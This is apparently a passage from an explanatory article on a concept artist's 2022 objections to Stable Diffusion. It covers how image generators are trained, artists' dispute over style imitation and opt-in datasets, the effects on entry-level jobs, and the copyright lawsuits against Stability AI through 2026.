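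This kind of income matters more when the most satisfying jobs have small budgets. Split equally among *Saurian*'s 14 team members, the crowdfunding money would have come to less than $16,000 each, with nothing left for other expenses, on a game that took years to make. A concept artist also doesn't usually own the creatures he designs. In his caption for *Dakotaraptor*, Palmer assigns the design to Urvogel Games, and the Pokémon and Monster Hunter characters on his pins belong to other companies. When he changes jobs, he keeps his skill, his reputation and a following that will look for his table at a convention.

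## What Palmer said about AI image generators

On 14 August 2022, Palmer posted on Twitter about a new AI image generator. He wrote that it could apparently produce art that "looks 100% human made" and that, as an artist, he was "extremely concerned". Four days later, Waite (2022) reported in *Cyborg art* that people were arguing for and against the system in the replies.

The system was Stable Diffusion, from the British company Stability AI. In a second post that day, which the games site GamerBraves reproduced, Palmer said this AI was different because it was "explicitly trained on current working artists". He attached an example in which he said the AI had "tried to recreate" the logo of the artist it was imitating. He accused the system of wanting artists' jobs and called it "actively anti-artist". The post had more than 25,000 likes by the time the BBC published *Art is dead Dude*,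 an article on the dispute for which it interviewed him.

Few people could use Stable Diffusion yet. Stability AI announced a release to researchers on 10 August and let anyone download the model from about 22 August, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court of Justice's judgment in a picture agency's later lawsuit. Palmer was therefore probably reacting to pictures shared by people with early access. Such pictures tend to make a generator look better than it is, and GamerBraves mentions accounts that posted only the best results.

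He was more measured when he spoke to Kotaku Australia (2022) that month, calling the technology "fairly basic (but still impressive)" and saying it was advancing fast. Soon afterwards Jason Allen won $300 in a digital art competition at Colorado's state fair with a picture he had made in Midjourney, a rival generator. His win made Palmer's alarm about pictures that looked human-made harder to dismiss.

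### How a generator learns, and why it draws signatures

Stable Diffusion was trained on captioned pictures from the web. LAION, a German non-profit, searched a public archive of web pages for images and recorded each one's address beside its alt text, the hidden description that web pages attach to pictures. Its largest list has 5.85 billion entries, and the parts used to train the various versions of Stable Diffusion have about three billion. Stable Diffusion's developers then downloaded the pictures from those addresses. This is scraping, the automatic collection of material from websites, usually without asking the people who made it.

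During training, software adds random noise to a compressed version of a picture. A neural network receives the noisy version and the caption and estimates which part is noise. The software measures the error and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce it. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until it has a picture that fits the prompt.

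The finished model doesn't keep a library of pictures to cut up. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the judge in the Getty case, wrote that it does not store its training data, and Getty did not argue otherwise. The model's size also makes a library implausible. One user put it at 4 gigabytes, or little more than one byte for each of three billion training pictures, which is less than a single coloured pixel normally takes up. That is an average, though, and a network can learn a picture much more closely if it appears unusually often in the training data.

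The same process can produce a false signature. Painters often sign in a corner, and Getty lays a grey banner with its name over the pictures on its websites. A network trained on enough of these pictures learns that they usually have a mark in a certain place, much as it learns that faces have eyes. It then draws something that looks like a mark, often with garbled letters. Stability AI accepted in court that its model could produce Getty's watermarks, but argued that users had to contrive this deliberately. The judge found that early versions had infringed Getty's trade marks by generating pictures with the watermark of iStock, a Getty brand, according to the New Law Journal's *NLJ this week*.

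Palmer's statement that the system "tried to recreate" the logo therefore describes the technology quite well. A recognisable imitation of one artist's logo would be good evidence that the training data included that artist's work, but it wouldn't prove that the system had pasted in part of a picture. Jon Juárez, an artist who has worked with Square Enix and Microsoft, told Kotaku Australia that the programs were designed to remove signatures and watermarks. Nothing in the training method the court described does that, and the marks that kept appearing are evidence against his claim.

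### Was it "explicitly trained" on working artists?

Palmer was right that working artists' pictures were in the training data, but "explicitly" overstates the case if it means the developers singled those artists out. LAION collected captioned images of every kind, including photographs from Getty's websites. The names of the subsets used for Stable Diffusion suggest that LAION sorted pictures by resolution and attractiveness, not by who made them. Filtering for attractive pictures may well have favoured professional illustration, but that is different from targeting living artists.

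Like Stable Diffusion, other image generators were trained on other people's pictures. LAION's decision to publish its list was more unusual, and it let outsiders see which pictures were on it. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society, which collects payments for British artists, complained to the BBC that artists had no safeguards to help them identify their works in such databases and opt out. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst soon partly remedied this with Have I Been Trained, a website where people could search the images.

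Within weeks, "explicitly trained" was literally true of some models. On 26 August 2022, Google announced DreamBooth, a technique for teaching an existing generator a new person, object or style from a handful of pictures. An engineer at Amazon's cloud business released a version for Stable Diffusion 11 days later. Baio (2022), *Invasive Diffusion*, describes how Ogbogu Kalu, a student in Canada, trained Stable Diffusion to imitate Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles, using 32 of her illustrations. Kalu put the resulting model online for anyone to use, with her name as the word that triggered the style. The training took about two and a half hours and cost less than two dollars.

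Mengert told Baio that she found it invasive and would have refused if Kalu had asked. She could not have given permission for all the pictures anyway, because clients such as Disney owned some of them. She also thought the imitation was poor because it picked up brush textures, colours and some shapes, which she called the surface of her work, but missed the expressions and characters that people hired her for. Kalu said that the training was legal and that nobody can copyright a style, but he conceded that this case "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". He later took her name off the model.

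Baio explained that before DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion could imitate only artists whose work appeared often enough in its training data. Many lesser-known artists were therefore safe from close imitation when Palmer wrote his posts. A few weeks later, anyone who collected a few dozen of their pictures could have a custom model made to imitate them.

### Opt in or opt out

On 15 August Palmer wrote that training sets should instead be "public facing and opt in only". He said it was up to developers to find images ethically, not up to artists "to keep cutting the head off the endless AI hydra".

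LAION's list already met the first half of that demand, but Stability AI offered the reverse of the second half, an opt-out for artists. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told the BBC that the company was working on ways for artists to upload their portfolios and ask online services not to use their styles. In a statement to the US Congress, Stability AI (2023) added that its training datasets respected robots.txt, a file websites use to tell automated collectors what to leave alone, and that it would honour artists' opt-out requests in future versions.

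An opt-out makes artists do the work, which Palmer had objected to. Artists who post on a site like DeviantArt don't control its robots.txt file. A request that takes effect in the next version also doesn't change the copies of the model already on people's computers. Stability AI said users had downloaded the open version of Stable Diffusion more than 200,000 times by October 2022.

Palmer's opt-in rule wouldn't by itself protect artists' styles, because a generator trained without any paintings or illustrations can still pick up a style from a few examples. Someone could then do what Kalu did without a generator trained on scraped art. The rule would give artists a say over the large datasets, and probably a chance to charge for the use of their work in them. To protect their styles, it would also have to cover the small sets of pictures that individuals collect at home, where it would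 be very hard to enforce.

### A week's work in seconds

In his BBC interview, Palmer said an artist copying his style might spend a week on one picture, while a machine could produce hundreds in that time. He distinguished the machine's copying from taking inspiration from other artists and called it "directly stealing their essence in a way".

His figure was far too low. Stability AI advertised that an ordinary home graphics card could make a picture in a few seconds. At five seconds each, that is 720 pictures an hour. By mid-October, Mostaque was saying users of the company's own website had made more than 170 million pictures.

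Commercial artists were already used to imitation. One games artist, whom Kotaku Australia called Frank, described client meetings where somebody held up the work of an artist he knew and told him to "make it like that". Floris Didden, art director at the design studio Karakter, said that artists look at each other's work for style and ideas all the time and "massively feed off each other". He thought a programmer was doing the same thing through the AI.

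Palmer's own career partly supports Didden's argument. His realistic Pokémon owe a good deal to the look of Monster Hunter, and on *Detective Pikachu* he and his colleagues traced over Ken Sugimori's drawings, though they were working for a studio with a licence. He can hardly object to borrowing as such, so his objection makes more sense as one about quantity. A human imitator needs years of training and then a week for each picture, which limits the number of imitations, and most imitators develop habits of their own along the way. A generator removes that limit. Didden accepted part of this. He doubted that feeding pictures to an AI broke copyright law, but he thought the developers owed the artists something morally, and that an AI trained to match one artist's style perfectly must violate that artist's rights somehow.

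Lionel Bently, a professor of intellectual property law at Cambridge, told the BBC that using somebody else's style is not generally an infringement in the UK. An artist would have to show that the AI's output reproduced a significant part of the original expression in a particular picture from the training data. Pictures that merely looked like Palmer's work would not be enough, however many there were. The complaint about "stealing their essence" is a moral one that copyright law does not obviously cover.

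### Beginners and small commissions

Palmer thought AI image generators threatened entry-level artists more than famous ones. He told Kotaku Australia that he could easily imagine a single artist or art director using AI to replace five to ten entry-level artists. He said the industry so often puts speed ahead of quality that a tidied-up, "good enough" picture would do for many jobs. He had also seen self-published authors say how great it would be not to have to hire an artist. Many professionals had started with small commissions like theirs, and he worried that the next generation would not find steady work at that level.

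Palmer had worked at Ubisoft's San Francisco studio, which Kotaku associates with *Rocksmith* and a *South Park* game. His first professional job was for a publisher of board and card games, and private clients paid for several of his Pokémon drawings. Travis Wright, another experienced artist, named card games and tabletop role-playing games among the businesses likely to use AI instead of paying somebody. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who later became one of the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Stability AI, also expected entry-level and less visible jobs to disappear. She added that professionals still had to correct the AI's mistakes.

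Mostaque told the BBC that he wasn't worried about putting artists out of work. He compared Stable Diffusion to Excel, which "didn't put the accountants out of work", and said he still paid his own accountants. But the people who use Excel for accounts are mostly accountants, who get more done with it. Stability AI had promoted its model as a way for "billions of people to create stunning art within seconds", and those people would include self-published authors who no longer need an illustrator. Mostaque further weakened his case when the BBC asked what he would say to young artists. He said that illustration design jobs were "very tedious" and that "you are a tool" in them, and he advised artists to make money from AI instead.

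Palmer's ratio of one to between five and ten is a guess, which he presented as a scenario he could imagine. It doesn't account for the possibility that studios will order more pictures if they become cheaper. Some of the work would also be hard to hand over to image generators. Palmer spent much of his time on *Detective Pikachu* redrawing creatures in response to notes, and Wright thought there would always be a need for someone who could give an art director exactly what he wants. But artists usually learned that skill in junior jobs, so if Palmer is right about those jobs, studios may eventually run short of experienced artists.

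Palmer's prediction about beginners is plausible, and people who hire and train artists shared it, but forecasts made in 2022 are not evidence that it came true. A fair test would track junior jobs and small commissions over several years and separate the effect of AI from the usual ups and downs of film and games. Counting the pictures people generate isn't enough, because most of them would never have been paid commissions.

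### What he liked about DALL-E 2

Palmer had tried DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and enjoyed it. He told Kotaku Australia that the technology had "tremendous benefits" for artists, which was part of why it was "such a headache". It could suggest loose compositions, colour patterns and lighting, which an artist could then refine with a trained eye. He liked pushing it to create things with no close match in real life, though he found it was not very good at this yet.

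Given these remarks, Palmer's phrase "actively anti-artist" seems aimed more at how Stability AI had built and released its system than at image generators in general. Ortiz took a similar position. She could see herself using generated pictures as references for light or texture, but objected to companies profiting from copyrighted work without offering a way to opt out.

Palmer's latest traceable comments on AI are from 2022. He may have said more or changed his mind since then, so his comments on the first public version of Stable Diffusion may not reflect his view of today's systems.

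### Fan art and training data

Palmer became known for drawing characters that belong to Nintendo and its partners, and he sells books, prints and pins of them. An obvious objection to his opt-in rule is that fan artists don't usually ask permission either.

A fan-art print of Charizard may be easier to challenge in court than a generated picture of a new dragon with scales like Palmer's, because copyright can protect a character but, as Bently said, generally doesn't protect a style. Palmer was also stricter about his own work than his treatment of Nintendo's would suggest, since the licence on his *Zapdos* picture forbids others to sell or alter it.

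There are still good reasons to treat Palmer's fan art and AI image generators differently. Palmer credits the characters to their owner, and nobody would mistake his pictures for official ones. They compete very little with the games and may advertise them. They also got him hired for the film. A generator can compete directly with the artists whose pictures it was trained on, at almost no cost per picture. The owners of Pokémon can also afford to sue a fan artist whenever they choose, while the BBC noted that few artists have the means to fight an AI company.

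The big film studios do have the means to sue. When Palmer's posts were spreading, one Twitter user suggested feeding Disney's characters into the image generators to see how quickly somebody shut the generators down. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros have since taken Midjourney to court. Grant (2026) reported in *Midjourney strikes back* that Midjourney was demanding that the studios disclose their own internal use of AI.

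Palmer's position is still not wholly consistent. If taking others' work without permission is wrong in itself, much of his early work was wrong too. His case is stronger if it rests on the harm to the people whose work developers take, and on how little those people can do about it.

### In the courts

The lawsuit closest to Palmer's complaint is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which a group of artists filed in California in January 2023. They are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, the AI company Runway and DeviantArt, the website where Palmer built much of his following. In 2024 Judge William Orrick let the artists pursue the theory that the image model is itself an infringing copy, but said the theory would depend on whether the model contains their works in some form.

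That question is still open. On 28 September 2026, Orrick postponed the next major hearing by several months, to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). At that hearing, he will consider whether the plaintiffs can represent a larger class of artists and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. He has not set a trial date, but he wrote that he did not expect to allow more delays.

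Getty's case in London went further but left the main issue undecided. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It then argued more narrowly that bringing the finished model into the country was like importing an infringing copy. The judge rejected this in November 2025, writing that a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). In a further ruling that December, she allowed Getty to appeal on this point and had the order state that Getty had abandoned the training claims, so that nobody could later say the court had decided them (High Court of Justice, 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*).

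The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates that the appeal will leave some matters open whoever wins.

Getty is also suing Stability AI in California over more than 12 million photographs. The court refused to dismiss most of Getty's claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). That case can deal with training directly, but the jury trial is scheduled for 18 January 2028, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025).

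Stability AI has been relying on the distinction that Bently drew in 2022. In October 2026 it and two other companies asked a court to throw out a suit over about 104,000 car photographs, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). They argued that the training was fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without a licence. Palmer had complained that generators take an artist's look, but the companies argued that the generated pictures copied only a photographic "look" and that nobody owns a look.
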